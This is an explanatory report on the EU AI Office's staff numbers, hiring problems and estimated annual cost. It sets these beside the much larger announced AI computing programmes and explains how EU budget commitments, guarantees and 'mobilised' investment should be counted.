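# EU AI Office resources compared with InvestAI, the AI gigafactories and the AI factories

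## What are the AI Office and the AI investment programmes, and what counts as EU money?

The European AI Office is the part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, that enforces the EU's rules on general-purpose AI models. These models can perform many different tasks, and include those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Since 2024 the Commission has also launched programmes to build computing capacity for AI in Europe, and has attached far larger sums to them than to the office. The largest is InvestAI, a February 2025 initiative to "mobilise" €200 billion. In EU usage, mobilising money means bringing about investment from all sources, and most of it need not come from the EU. The size of InvestAI is therefore not directly comparable with the cost of running the AI Office.

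### The office and the programmes

The Commission created the AI Office through the *Commission Decision of 24 January 2024 establishing the European Artificial Intelligence Office* (2024), which took effect on 21 February 2024. The Office is part of the Commission's digital department, the Directorate-General for Communications Networks, Content and Technology (DG CONNECT), rather than an independent agency, and works under that department's annual plan. Its staff develop methods for testing general-purpose models, monitor whether developers follow the rules and investigate possible breaches. They also promote the use of AI in Europe, including by working with startups. The OECD's entry *EU AI Office* (2026) lists coordination of the AI factories network among the Office's tasks, so the Office does not belong only to the regulatory side of this comparison.

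The rules are in the AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024. Most of the Act concerns particular uses of AI, which it sorts by risk. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists nine practices that the Act bans. A separate chapter, applicable since August 2025, covers general-purpose models. Their developers must document them, and developers of the most advanced models, those with "systemic risk", must also assess and reduce the risks. The AI Office alone supervises these developers across the EU.

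The computing programmes run mainly through the European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking, or EuroHPC. A joint undertaking is a legal body in which the EU and other partners pool money for one purpose, in this case supercomputers. EuroHPC was created in 2018 and has procured 12 supercomputers so far (EuroHPC JU, 2026). Its members are the EU, the participating states (some of them outside the EU) and industry associations. *Council Regulation (EU) 2021/1173* (2021), which gave EuroHPC its present form, allows the EU to supply at most half of the combined budgetary commitments. It also extends EuroHPC to the end of 2033, six years after the budget that now funds it ends.

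An AI factory is a publicly co-funded centre built around a EuroHPC supercomputer. It offers computing time and expert help to companies and researchers. The Commission presented the idea in January 2024 and announced the first seven sites that December. EuroHPC JU's *AI Factories* page now lists 19, along with 13 "antennas" that also support small companies.

AI gigafactories are planned as larger versions of the AI factories. The Commission's February 2025 proposal described sites with around 100,000 of the latest AI chips, about four times as many as the AI factories then in preparation. EuroHPC had no power to support such sites until *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (2026) entered into force on 20 January 2026. The Council defines them as large facilities that can handle the whole life of very large AI models, from development to everyday use at scale. EuroHPC would select consortia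 by tender to build and operate them.

InvestAI is an initiative to mobilise €200 billion of investment in AI, including €20 billion for gigafactories. European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen launched it on 11 February 2025 at the AI Action Summit in Paris. It has no budget line of its own. According to the Commission's launch text, *EU launches InvestAI initiative to mobilise €200 billion of investment* (2025), its initial funding would come from existing programmes, and member states could add some of their regional development money. The text also describes a "layered" fund, whose shares carry different risks and returns. The EU budget would take on risk so that other investors face less of it.

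### From a seven-year ceiling to a payment

EU spending is based on a multiannual budget, officially called the multiannual financial framework (MFF). By law it must cover at least five years, and it nearly always covers seven. The current one runs from 2021 to 2027. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *What is the multiannual financial framework?* (2018), updated in 2021, puts it at €1,210.9 billion in current prices, spread over more than 40 programmes and funds. The same budget is €1,074.3 billion in 2018 prices, so two EU totals can differ by about an eighth solely because they use different price years.

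These totals limit what the EU may spend in each policy area. The money becomes available only through yearly budgets, so a programme's planned seven-year total depends on seven annual decisions. The European Commission's *How is the EU budget prepared?* describes the procedure. The Commission must propose a draft by 1 September, and usually does so in June. The Council, which represents the national governments, and the European Parliament then amend it. If they disagree, a joint committee has 21 days to find a compromise. If the year begins without a budget, the EU may spend no more than a twelfth of the previous year's amount each month.

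Each yearly budget has separate figures for commitments and payments. EUbusiness reproduces the Commission's example of a bridge that the EU agrees to co-finance. The commitment is the full amount the EU agrees to cover, and it is made in one year. The payments are the bills for the work, which may arrive over several years. Money that the EU has committed but not yet paid is known by its French name, *reste à liquider*, or RAL. A large RAL need not mean that a project is in trouble, since the EU pays only as projects meet their conditions.

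The meaning of "committed" varies even in official use. The European Commission's page about spending ceilings calls commitment appropriations "legally binding promises to spend money", while the glossary of the European Commission (2019) defines them as the total cost of legal obligations that the EU *could* sign in the year. The glossary's definition fits the law better, because the EU's Financial Regulation, the rulebook for its budget, separates reserving money from taking on a legal obligation to spend it. A budgetary commitment reserves money for later payments, according to the definition reproduced in the European Union Agency for Railways' entry *Budgetary commitment*. A legal commitment is the act that creates the obligation behind those payments, such as a contract, according to the agency's entry *Legal commitment*. Officials can cancel all or part of a reservation, as the agency's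 entry *Decommitment* explains, so money that the EU has reserved but not yet promised to anyone in particular can still go elsewhere.

No budget ceiling has yet been set for the years after 2027. In July 2025 the Commission proposed a budget of nearly €2 trillion for 2028–2034. The Council of the EU's *The EU's long-term budget for 2028–2034* records a revised negotiating text with figures on 11 June 2026, and EU4Armenia's *EU publishes explainer on its long-term budget for 2028–2034* (2026) still described the budget as a proposal that September. A sum that the Commission foresees for 2029, for example, depends first on the adoption of the 2028–2034 budget, then on the yearly budget and finally on a contract.

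### Grants, purchases and guarantees

Three EU programmes matter most for AI. The Digital Europe Programme pays for putting digital technology to use in fields such as supercomputing, AI and cybersecurity. The European Commission gives its budget as over €8.1 billion for 2021–2027. Horizon Europe is the EU's research and innovation programme. Both help fund EuroHPC. Under the 2021 regulation, Digital Europe pays towards the machines, while Horizon Europe pays for research on the underlying technology and on applications. Money from both programmes leaves the EU budget, either as a grant to a project or as payment for equipment.

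InvestEU is mainly a guarantee, under which the EU promises to bear part of the losses if investments by the European Investment Bank (EIB) and other partner institutions go wrong. The EU hopes not to spend this money, whereas it expects to spend the money for a grant. The European Union Agency for Railways' *Budgetary guarantee* entry gives the legal definition as an "irrevocable and unconditional" obligation on the EU budget that others can call upon if a specified event occurs.

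The investment announced for an EU fund can be many times the money the EU sets aside for it. InvestEU's *How does the Fund work?* describes the fund as first designed, with a guarantee of €26.2 billion. The EU sets aside 40% of that, about €10.5 billion, in case the banks call on the guarantee. The rest is a contingent liability, which the EU would have to pay only if losses exceeded the reserve. The fund's managers expect the guarantee to generate at least €372 billion of public and private investment, or about €14 for each euro of guarantee and €35 for each euro in reserve.

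These expectations are for the programme as a whole and do not establish that any particular investment needed the guarantee. The fund also serves housing, transport and small businesses, and AI is not its main focus. Research, innovation and digitisation together had €6.6 billion of the original guarantee. *Regulation (EU) 2025/2005 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) raised the total guarantee by €2.9 billion to €29.05 billion and kept the 40% rate, which meant an extra reserve of €1.16 billion. The legislators expected the increase, together with fuller use of older EU financing schemes, to bring about some €55 billion of additional investment. InvestEU reports that by May 2026 its investment committee had approved operations using up to €28.1 billion of guarantee.

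### Whose money, and how certain

Two questions sort any announced sum: who provides the money, and how sure is it?

The money can come from the EU budget, national budgets or private capital. EU and national money can be hard to separate, because member states spend a good deal of money that they receive from the EU, such as grants and loans from its pandemic recovery fund, the Recovery and Resilience Facility. The 2021 EuroHPC regulation ruled out counting money from that fund as a national contribution. The 2026 amendment allows this for both AI factories and gigafactories, provided that member states transferred the money to EuroHPC by 31 August 2026. A state that has to put in at least as much as the EU can therefore use money that came from the EU for part of its share. It makes sense to count such money as national, since the national government chooses where it goes, and to note its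 origin where anyone has disclosed it.

EIB loans do not fit well under any of the three sources, so they belong on a separate line. The member states own the bank, but its loans do not come out of their budgets or the EU's, and borrowers must repay them.

Money can be *firm*, *indicative* or *hoped for*, depending on how certain it is. It is firm when a public body is legally bound to pay it once a contract is signed and its conditions are met. The contract can be a grant agreement or a signed promise to buy computing time in advance. Money is indicative when an official document foresees it but later budgets or decisions must still confirm it. The wording usually shows this. In the 2026 EuroHPC amendment, the Council writes of contributions of "up to" certain amounts, distributed "indicatively", with increases "subject to budgetary availability". Such wording is normal in a law that sets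 maximums, and much indicative money does get spent, but nobody can yet sue for it. Money is hoped for when the body announcing it neither controls it nor has a binding promise from those who do. This covers most private investment in launch announcements, often signalled by verbs such as "mobilise" and "unlock".

Guarantees need a separate counting rule because the EU is bound by them but may never have to pay. Once the Commission has signed an agreement with a bank, the cash reserve behind the guarantee can reasonably count as firm EU money. The remaining exposure is worth reporting beside the reserve but not adding to it. The investment that the guarantee is meant to attract counts only as hoped-for until investors sign.

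### An invented €100 announcement

Suppose the Commission announces €100 for AI computing. A signed contract binds the EU to pay €5 and the host country to pay another €5. A planning document includes a further €25 of public money, which the EU and national governments have yet to approve. The Commission expects private companies to invest the remaining €65.

| Reading | What it includes | Headline |
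|---|---|---|
| Total investment | All sources, at any degree of certainty | €100 |
| Public money | EU and national, firm and indicative | €35 |
| Firm public money | The EU contract and the national match | €10 |
| Firm EU money | The EU contract alone | €5 |

Every figure in the table is accurate under its own label, but the claim "EU to invest €100 in AI" overstates the firm EU contribution twentyfold. The Commission could also present this gap as an achievement by saying that each of its euros brings in 19 more. That ratio would include €65 that no investor has promised and €25 that no budget authority has approved.

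The announcement does not include a split of the €25, so if all the plans came true, total EU money could be anywhere between €5 and €30. If a matching rule requires national governments to supply at least half of the €25, the EU's part of it cannot exceed €12.50, and total EU money cannot exceed €17.50.

The firm contribution of €5 may not be new money. If it comes from a programme whose budget the EU had already adopted, the announcement assigns existing money to a purpose without increasing EU spending. Adding the €5 to that programme's total would then count it twice.

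The figures also change over time. If the contract runs for five years and the EU pays in equal instalments, its accounts after one year will show €5 committed, €1 paid and €4 outstanding. The €1 is the amount to compare with an office's annual running costs.

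## How many people work at the AI Office, and how many on model safety?

The AI Office had more than 140 staff in mid-2026. Between 36 and a little over 40 of them worked in its AI Safety unit, which assesses the most advanced general-purpose models.

The AI Office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its safety unit, according to a written reply from Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty. She added that most had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. Piotr Müller, a Polish member of the European Parliament, had asked how many officials worked on advanced models and whether the EU had the technical capacity to enforce its rules on them, following revelations about Mythos, a model from the US company Anthropic. Pisonero Hernández reported the reply in June 2026 in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI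 Office*.

### From plan to headcount

The Commission's staffing plans for the Office grew before it opened. In January 2024 the Commission told national diplomats that the Office would need about 100 people, 20 from within the Commission and 80 from outside it. Euronews (2024), drawing on minutes of the meeting, reported that several countries, including Denmark, Finland and Sweden, wanted assurance that the Office would have enough staff. By late May the Commission planned to have more than 140 people when the Office began work on 16 June 2024, according to the Law Society Gazette's *EU’s AI office to employ more than 140* (2024).

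The Office was still far short of that number eight months later. An article in European Business Review called the Office "massively understaffed" and put its staff at around 85 people in early 2025. Counts from Euronews (2025), the EU's open data portal data.europa.eu (*The European AI Office*) and Transformer (*Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*) show its growth over the rest of that year.

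| Date | Staff in the whole Office | Source |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | About 100 (plan) | Euronews |
| May 2024 | More than 140 (plan) | Law Society Gazette |
| Early 2025 | About 85 | European Business Review |
| May 2025 | 100, with 140 planned by the end of the year | Euronews |
| Mid-2025 | More than 100 | data.europa.eu |
| Autumn 2025 | More than 125, with 35 more planned by the end of the year | Transformer |
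| June 2026 | More than 140 | Pisonero Hernández |

The Office seems to have fallen short of the autumn 2025 plan, which implied about 160 people by the end of that year. It added some 40 people between early 2025 and that autumn, then perhaps 15 more by June 2026. The later figures are rounded minimums, so the slowdown may be smaller than it looks. The European Commission also updates its public figures slowly. Its web page, *European AI Office*, still listed "more than 125" staff after 7 May 2026, a few weeks before Virkkunen's reply.

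### What the six units do

The Office is a directorate of DG CONNECT with six units and two advisers. Two of the units do most of the enforcement. Regulation and Compliance (unit A.2) helps investigate and penalise breaches of the AI Act. AI Safety (unit A.3) enforces the Act's chapter on general-purpose models and tries to prevent large-scale risks from the most advanced ones, according to 80,000 Hours' careers page *European Union, AI Office*.

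The other four units mostly promote AI. EUbusiness reproduces the Commission's May 2024 description of three of them:

- Excellence in AI and Robotics funds research and development. It also coordinates GenAI4EU, an initiative to bring generative models into industry and the public sector.
- AI for Societal Good runs the Office's international work on uses such as weather modelling and cancer diagnosis.
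- AI Innovation and Policy Coordination follows trends and investment, encourages companies to adopt AI and supports the creation of AI factories.

The fourth, AI in Health and Life Sciences, was not among the five units of 2024, but data.europa.eu listed it a year later. The two advisers are a lead scientific adviser and an adviser for international affairs.

At the end of July 2026, the two enforcement units together had 71 people, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*. If the whole Office still had a little over 140, about half its staff worked elsewhere, in research, robotics, health and innovation policy. The total therefore overstates how many people oversee AI developers, and it overstates safety capacity even more, since it is three and a half to four times the size of the safety unit.

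A growing share of the office's staff works on enforcement. According to the European Business Review, only about 30 of the roughly 85 staff in early 2025 worked specifically on implementing the AI Act. Compared with the 71 people in the two units in July 2026, that would mean roughly three-quarters of the growth since early 2025 went to enforcement. The comparison is rough because people outside the two units may also have worked on the Act in 2025.

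Not everyone in the safety unit is a technical specialist. In August 2025, the European Commission's *Administrative Agent* (2025) advertised a secretarial and administrative post there. But the unit can also draw on people who are not included in any headcount of the Office. A panel of 60 independent experts supports the Commission's supervision of general-purpose models, and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, assists DG CONNECT, which also has a separate cybersecurity unit.

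### Why the counts of summer 2026 differ

Virkkunen gave a figure of "over 40" in June, but *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026), published on 28 July, gives 36. The Commission gained its full enforcement powers over general-purpose models five days later. Either figure could be rounded to "about 40".

The two units had 71 people combined, so if 36 worked in the safety unit, 35 worked in Regulation and Compliance. If the safety unit instead had more than 40, Regulation and Compliance had at most 30.

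The gap of at least five people has several possible explanations, and neither figure came with a definition that would show which is right. Timing alone explains little. A parliamentary reply may use numbers that are some weeks or months old, but in a growing unit an older number should be lower, and here it is higher. Several people could have left in June and July, but that would be a lot for a unit of this size, just before its new powers began.

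A difference in what was counted seems likelier to me than a sudden exodus, though this is a guess.

One of the two figures may leave out some "external" staff, such as contract agents, seconded experts and agency workers, whom civil service counts often list separately from people in permanent or temporary posts. The higher figure could also include posts that the Commission had assigned to the unit but not yet filled. The Office had vacancies that July, when the European Commission's *Legal Officer* (2026) advertised a post for a lawyer in Regulation and Compliance and its *Administrative Assistant* (2026) advertised one for an assistant in the same unit.

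*EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026), published in September by the Czech site AI Founders, wrongly presented the figure of 36 as the whole EU-level enforcement team. That figure leaves out the 30 to 35 people in Regulation and Compliance, as well as the national authorities that supervise most other AI systems. The item was about an open letter that asked for 160 staff by 2030.

### Contracts and the hiring procedure

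The Commission's staff fall into a few legal categories. Officials hold permanent posts, normally won through an open competition. Temporary agents fill posts in the same staffing plan, usually for a limited period. Contract agents work outside that plan on fixed-term contracts, and seconded national experts are on loan from their governments. The AI Office also uses seconded experts for policy work. In late 2025 it advertised a post in unit A.4, initially for two years, in the European Commission's *Vacancy notice for a post of seconded national expert*.

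Much of the Office's advertised recruitment has been for contract agents. In its first call, in March 2024, the Office sought technology specialists as contract agents to oversee general-purpose models (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *The AI Office is hiring*). The Commission has hired policy staff in the same way, for example through its *Policy Officer* (2025) notice for the Societal Good unit.

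Contract agents can generally work at the Commission for no more than six years, including time at other EU institutions, according to the European Commission's *IT Service Officer* (2026), a notice from another department. The specialists who joined from the 2024 calls will therefore start to reach the limit around 2030, unless they move to another kind of post. By then they will be among the few people with long experience of supervising these models.

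Under the latest call, the European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026), candidates fill in a form for the Office and register in a separate database run by EPSO, the EU's personnel selection office. When a job opens, DG CONNECT searches the applications for the best matches and may invite those people to a multiple-choice test, an interview or both. Passing the test does not guarantee an offer. Candidates must be citizens of a member state, know one official EU language thoroughly and have a satisfactory command of another.

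Hiring has been slow. Recruitment from the March 2024 calls for technology specialists and administrative assistants was still under way nine months later, according to the European Commission's *Job opportunities at the European AI Office for Legal and Policy backgrounds* (2024). Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group that works on AI risk, told Transformer that some candidates took other jobs while they waited.

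### Pay and nationality

Pay is the other common complaint. Transformer found that vacancies in autumn 2025 offered between $55,000 and $120,000 a year, on which EU staff pay little tax. Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament who worked on the AI Act, said that these would be good salaries in almost any other sector. Leading AI companies pay far more, and their technical staff can easily earn over a million dollars a year. The Commission's pay scales are fixed, so managers have little room to raise an offer for a particular candidate. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, can pay more than the usual civil service rates.

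The citizenship rule further reduces the number of candidates. The British institute can hire people of nearly any nationality for many technical jobs, whereas the AI Office recruits from a pool of European AI talent that Siddhi Pal of the think tank Interface described as very small. Many of those experts have moved to the United States or prefer European cities with larger AI industries than Brussels.

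EU institutions can make exceptions to the rule, but prominent exceptions draw political opposition. When the Commission chose the American economist Fiona Scott Morton for a senior competition post in 2023, critics including French President Emmanuel Macron objected and she withdrew, according to a Euronews report on the Office's search for a scientific adviser.

Hiring managers also face pressure to balance the nationalities of the 27 member states. András Baneth, a consultant on EU staffing, doubted that any fixed rule requires this and thought the pressure came from an unspoken political wish, though the Commission's vacancy notices do refer to a list of under-represented member states.

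Some strong candidates have joined despite these obstacles. The Commission recruited 27 technology specialists through its two hiring rounds in 2024. The safety unit's early staff included Jan Brauner from Oxford and the research organisation RAND, Simon Möller from Google, and Friederike Grosse-Holz from the British institute. In 2025, at least two people left the AI Office for that institute.

### The two senior vacancies

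The AI Safety unit still had no permanent head in September 2025, about 15 months after the Office opened. MLex then reported that Matthieu Delescluse, who has two decades of experience in digital policy, was the new head. In June 2024, Table.Media's *Executive Moves* (2024) had relayed a report that Dragoș Tudorache, who had helped lead the European Parliament's work on the AI Act, would take the job, but he did not.

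It took longer to find a lead scientific adviser, who advises on evaluating general-purpose models. The vacancy therefore mattered most while the Office was working out how to test them. Applications closed in December 2024, but the post was still vacant when MLex reported Delescluse's appointment the following year. By the end of July 2026, the Commission had appointed Alessandro Abate, a professor at the University of Oxford, according to Politis. The rules for general-purpose models had by then applied for almost a year, and the Commission was days away from gaining the power to enforce them.

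### The posts planned for 2027

The European Commission expects about 40 openings for contract agents at the AI Office during 2027, mainly in the Regulation and Compliance unit and the AI Safety unit. The call for applications, which closed on 8 September 2026, covered technology specialists, lawyers, operations staff and paralegals. The technical profiles included model evaluation, security, forecasting and the study of loss of control. The Commission has not fixed how many recruits each unit will get, and will place them according to their strengths and the Office's needs.

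If the Commission fills all 40 posts and nobody leaves, the two enforcement units will grow from 71 people to about 111. It is uncertain how many of the added staff will work on model safety, because the Office has also gained new work. In November 2025 the Commission proposed that the Office supervise AI systems whose provider also built the underlying general-purpose model, along with AI in very large online platforms and search engines. In that proposal, which the Council of the EU published, the Commission estimated that these tasks would require 53 full-time posts. The Office would fill 15 by reassigning current staff and would need 38 new ones. Shortly before the proposal, Bertuzzi (2025) had reported in *EU’s AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations* that the Office planned to hire all 53.

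The figure of 38 appeared again on 31 July 2026, when *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, described the Office as expanding by "an additional 38 people". These are probably much the same posts as the 40 or so in the 2027 call, so adding the two figures would count most of them twice. If they are the same posts, they are also late, because the November 2025 estimate was based on the extra staff being at work for the last six months of 2026.

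The figure of 40 posts is only indicative. The posts depend on the EU's 2027 budget and also on its multiannual budget for 2028–2034, because a one-year contract signed during 2027 runs into 2028. The Commission has reserved the right to postpone recruitment, change the number of posts or stop hiring.

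## What does the AI Office cost, and who pays?

The AI Office costs an estimated €17 million to €29 million a year, including about €3 million of outside contracts on AI safety. Its AI Safety unit accounts for €7 million to €11 million of that, if all those contracts are counted as part of the unit's costs. The ranges are wide because the Office has no budget line of its own and its headcounts combine officials with contract staff, who cost less.

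### No budget line of its own

The European Commission split the AI Office's costs by type in the January 2024 decision that founded the AI Office. DG CONNECT supplies officials from its existing staff, so their salaries stay in the Commission's general administrative budget. The Digital Europe Programme pays for contract agents and other external staff from its own administrative budget, and for the Office's operations from the money allocated to its AI objective.

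The decision specifies no amounts and provided no new money. The Commission relied on "redeployment", which in EU budgeting means moving posts or money from one purpose to another within an existing total.

The countries that asked the Commission about staffing in January 2024 also wanted to know how it would redistribute the money, as Kroet reported in *Commission’s staffing and financing of AI Office raises eyebrows in capitals* (2024). The Commission replied that it was not counting on extra financing within the 2021–2027 budget. Money for the Office's staff therefore had to come from something else in Digital Europe, though a hundred salaries would be a tiny share of a programme of more than €8 billion. Kroet's account of the minutes gives no figure for the cost of setting up the Office.

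Some early descriptions of the Office mention a "separate budget line". According to Digital Watch's *European Commission to establish European AI Office for EU AI Act enforcement*, the claim comes from a draft of the decision that the news site Euractiv obtained. The law firm Baker McKenzie repeated it in *The European Union unveils its Artificial Intelligence Office* (2024), after the Commission had adopted the final text, which does not mention a separate budget line.

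Almost two years later, the Commission was still using shared budget lines. The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), a proposal to amend the AI Act, charges the cost of new tasks for the Office to three existing lines: general administration, Digital Europe's support spending and Digital Europe's AI objective. The closest thing to a separate Office budget in that document is the €500,000 a year that Digital Europe's work programme for 2026 and 2027 sets aside for it.

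Some of the money comes from outside the EU, because countries of the European Free Trade Association, such as Norway, also contribute to the two Digital Europe budget lines.

### What the Commission estimated for each law

When the Commission proposes a law that will cost the EU money, it attaches a *legislative financial statement*, a standard form that estimates the staff and money needed, by year and by budget line. The form separates permanent and temporary posts from external staff, and new posts from those the Commission can fill by moving people. It is a forecast, and the posts and money still have to go through the yearly budget.

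The Commission's first financial statement for the AI Act dates from 2021, when the proposal included neither an AI Office nor a chapter on general-purpose models. It listed 10 posts for each year from 2023 and €760,000 a year for DG CONNECT's staff, according to the copy on EU Monitor, a site that tracks EU legislation. The Commission's average cost for a temporary agent in 2021 was €152,000 a year, according to EU Monitor's *Annexes to COM(2021)421* (2021), a copy of the financial statement for the EU's anti-money-laundering authority. At that rate, €760,000 covers exactly five posts, which suggests that the other five were for another body.

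The law that Parliament and the Council adopted in 2024 gave the Commission much more work, because it added the supervision of general-purpose models. The 2021 statement is therefore a poor guide to what the Office costs today.

The statement for the Digital Omnibus is more helpful. It covers the proposed supervision of AI systems built on their provider's own models and of AI in very large platforms and search engines. It also covers an EU-level "sandbox", run by the Office from 2028, where companies could test new systems under supervision. The 53 full-time posts for this work are for five officials and 48 external staff.

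| Item | Source of the money | 2026 (€ million) | 2027 (€ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five officials | Commission administration | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| 48 external staff | Digital Europe, support | 2.43 | 4.86 |
| Other administrative costs | Mostly Digital Europe, support | 0.24 | 1.45 |
| Operations | Digital Europe, AI objective | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| **Total** | | **4.11** | **7.75** |

The external staff cost half as much in 2026 because the Commission budgeted for only six months of work that year.

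About €6.3 million of the €7.75 million for 2027 is extra spending, which goes to external staff and their running costs. The other €1.4 million or so covers the five officials, who already work for the Commission, and €500,000 for operations that was already in Digital Europe's plans.

Even this may be too high, because the Commission was inconsistent about how many of the 48 external staff would be new. In the staffing table, 10 of them are people it already employs, so 38 are new. In a footnote, it treats all 48 as additional to the staffing level in the 2026 budget. If the table is right, the extra cost in 2027 is closer to €5.3 million.

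The European Commission planned to fund all of this from Digital Europe. For 2026 it would use the programme's administrative money. For 2027 it would transfer the €6.3 million from the AI objective, which funds the development and use of AI in Europe, so a larger enforcement staff would leave slightly less money for AI projects. The Commission justified the transfer by saying that the amendments contribute to the same aim.

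AI companies pay very little of the AI Office's costs. Under the proposal, the Commission would charge a fee to providers of certain high-risk systems that need an outside assessment before they go on sale. But its staffing table has no posts financed from fees.

### What the adopted amendment changed

The Council and Parliament agreed on the Digital Omnibus on 7 May 2026, and Parliament approved the deal on 16 June, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026). The law is now in force.

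The Commission had based its staffing estimate on the Office supervising "all" AI systems in the two categories, but the adopted law makes exceptions. CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* lists the exceptions to the Office's exclusive competence: AI covered by EU product legislation, certain high-risk systems, and AI used in law enforcement, border management, the courts and some financial institutions. National authorities supervise these instead, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* by AKOS, the Slovenian communications regulator. But the Office also received new investigatory powers, which take staff time to use.

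It is hard to tell whether the final law requires more or fewer staff than the Commission estimated. The Commission does not seem to have reduced its plans much, since it expects to recruit about 40 contract agents in 2027, close to the 38 new posts in the statement.

The adopted law did not create those posts. The financial statement accompanied the proposal but did not become part of the law, so Parliament and the Council could give the Office its new tasks in June 2026 without deciding the funding for 2027. The Commission said in the statement that it would request that year's transfer in the 2027 budget procedure.

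### The safety contracts

The Office also pays outside organisations to help it assess models, mainly through a tender called "Artificial Intelligence Act: Technical Assistance for AI Safety". The tender has six lots that organisations could bid for separately. Five cover particular risks and the sixth covers testing software. *EU AI Office Opens €9 Million Tender for GPAI Safety Monitoring* (2025), by the AI auditing company BABL AI, reports that the money comes from Digital Europe and that bids were due on 25 August 2025.

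The total was €9.08 million when the tender was first announced, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*. The split below comes from *Your AI Safety org could get EU funding up to €9.08M* (SamuelK, 2025), a post by someone who works for a procurement consultancy and wanted AI safety groups to bid.

| Lot | Subject | Value (€ million) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons | 1.80 |
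| 2 | Cyberattacks | 2.00 |
| 3 | Loss of control over AI systems | 1.80 |
| 4 | Harmful manipulation of people | 1.20 |
| 5 | Sociotechnical risks, such as discrimination | 1.20 |
| 6 | Software for testing AI agents | 1.08 |

The lots add up to the announced total. However, *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), on the Romanian tender site licitatia.ro, gives €9.33 million for the July 2025 call. The Commission may have raised one or more of the lots by €250,000 between the two notices. Both totals predate the bidding, and the signed contracts could be worth less.

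Contractors on each of the five risk lots hold workshops with the Office to model how a risk could lead to harm, and help set thresholds for concern, according to the notice text in the European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence Act*. They also adapt public tests and build new ones that only the Commission can see. The secrecy matters because a developer that knows a test can train its model to do well on it. The Office can order more demanding work as needed, such as red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model behave dangerously, and uplift studies, which measure how much a model helps people do harm. Under the sixth lot, the Office buys software and cloud support for testing models that act on their own, for example in a web browser.

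The research nonprofit FAR.AI leads the consortium for the CBRN lot, with SecureBio and SaferAI as partners and GovAI, Nemesys Insights and Equistamp as subcontractors. FAR.AI announced the award in February 2026 and expected the work to last three years (*FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium*, 2026). It is also a subcontractor for red-teaming on the manipulation lot.

The consultancy Technopolis Group won the lot on sociotechnical risks. It works with the Dutch research organisation TNO, Algorithm Audit, Wik-Consult and Spark, along with academics from Leiden and Oxford. The project began in January 2026 and runs to the end of 2028. Technopolis had already helped the Office prepare the code of practice for general-purpose models, a set of commitments developers can follow to show they comply with the Act.

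If all six lots last three years, the tender is worth about €3 million a year. At the Commission's rates, that would pay for about 30 contract agents, almost as many people as the safety unit employs. Outside experts probably charge more than contract agents cost, so the Office is probably getting fewer people for its money. But it can use specialists in biological weapons, for instance, without recruiting them under EU rules on pay and nationality.

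### An estimate of the yearly cost

In the Digital Omnibus statement, the Commission estimates that five officials will cost €940,000, or €188,000 each, and that 48 external staff will cost €4.858 million, or about €101,000 each. The external staff are 43 contract agents and five seconded national experts.

These rates are plausible. The 2021 statement for the anti-money-laundering authority used €152,000 for a temporary agent, €82,000 for a contract agent and €86,000 for a seconded expert. Both rates for the AI Office are nearly a quarter higher than their 2021 equivalents. The 2021 rates included €25,000 per person for overheads such as buildings and IT, and the newer ones probably do too.

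The low estimate below assumes that everyone is external staff, and the high estimate assumes that everyone is an official. Both estimates use 140 people for the whole Office, the lower bound of the "more than 140" in Virkkunen's reply. For the safety unit, the low estimate uses 36 people and the high estimate uses 40. Both count the whole tender towards the safety unit, since assessing these risks is that unit's job.

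| Estimated yearly cost | Whole Office (€ million) | AI Safety unit (€ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Staff, if all are external | 14.2 | 3.6 |
| Staff, if all are officials | 26.3 | 7.5 |
| Safety contracts | 3.0–3.1 | 3.0–3.1 |
| **Total, low to high** | **17–29** | **7–11** |

The Office employs both officials and external staff, so the true figure lies between the extremes of each range, probably in the lower half because much of the recruitment has been for contract agents. The original plan was for a fifth of the staff to come from within the Commission. If a fifth of today's staff are officials and the rest are external, the Office costs about €20 million a year and the safety unit between €7 million and €8 million. Digital Europe would then pay nearly three-quarters of the Office's cost, and the Commission's administrative budget would pay the rest.

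The estimate leaves out some costs. In the Digital Omnibus statement, "other" administrative spending in 2027 comes to about €27,000 per post on top of staff costs. If the whole Office spent at that rate, its total would rise by nearly €4 million. The code of practice work and any other contracts outside the tender would add more. Grants managed by the Office's innovation units are not a cost of the Office, since that money goes to AI projects.

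The cost will also rise if the Office grows as planned. Filling the 38 new external posts would add about €3.8 million a year in staff costs, equal to about a fifth of the €20 million.

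## Is the AI Office large enough for the powers it holds?

The AI Office probably has enough people to question the main AI developers about their models, but too few to check many of the answers itself. In late July 2026, a Commission official said that 38 people worked in the Office's AI Safety unit and 34 in Regulation and Compliance (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). The two units therefore had 72 people for the work described below.

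### From a request to a fine

Since 2 August 2026 the Office has had three main powers over developers of general-purpose models, each stronger than the one before. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) lists them by article of the AI Act. Under Article 91, the Office can require a developer to hand over technical documentation, summaries of training data and similar material. Under Article 92, if that material is not enough or the scientific panel warns of a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model and demand access to the source code or to an API, the interface through which other software uses the model. Under Article 93, it can order a developer to comply with the rules or reduce a risk, and in the worst cases it can have the model restricted, withdrawn or recalled.

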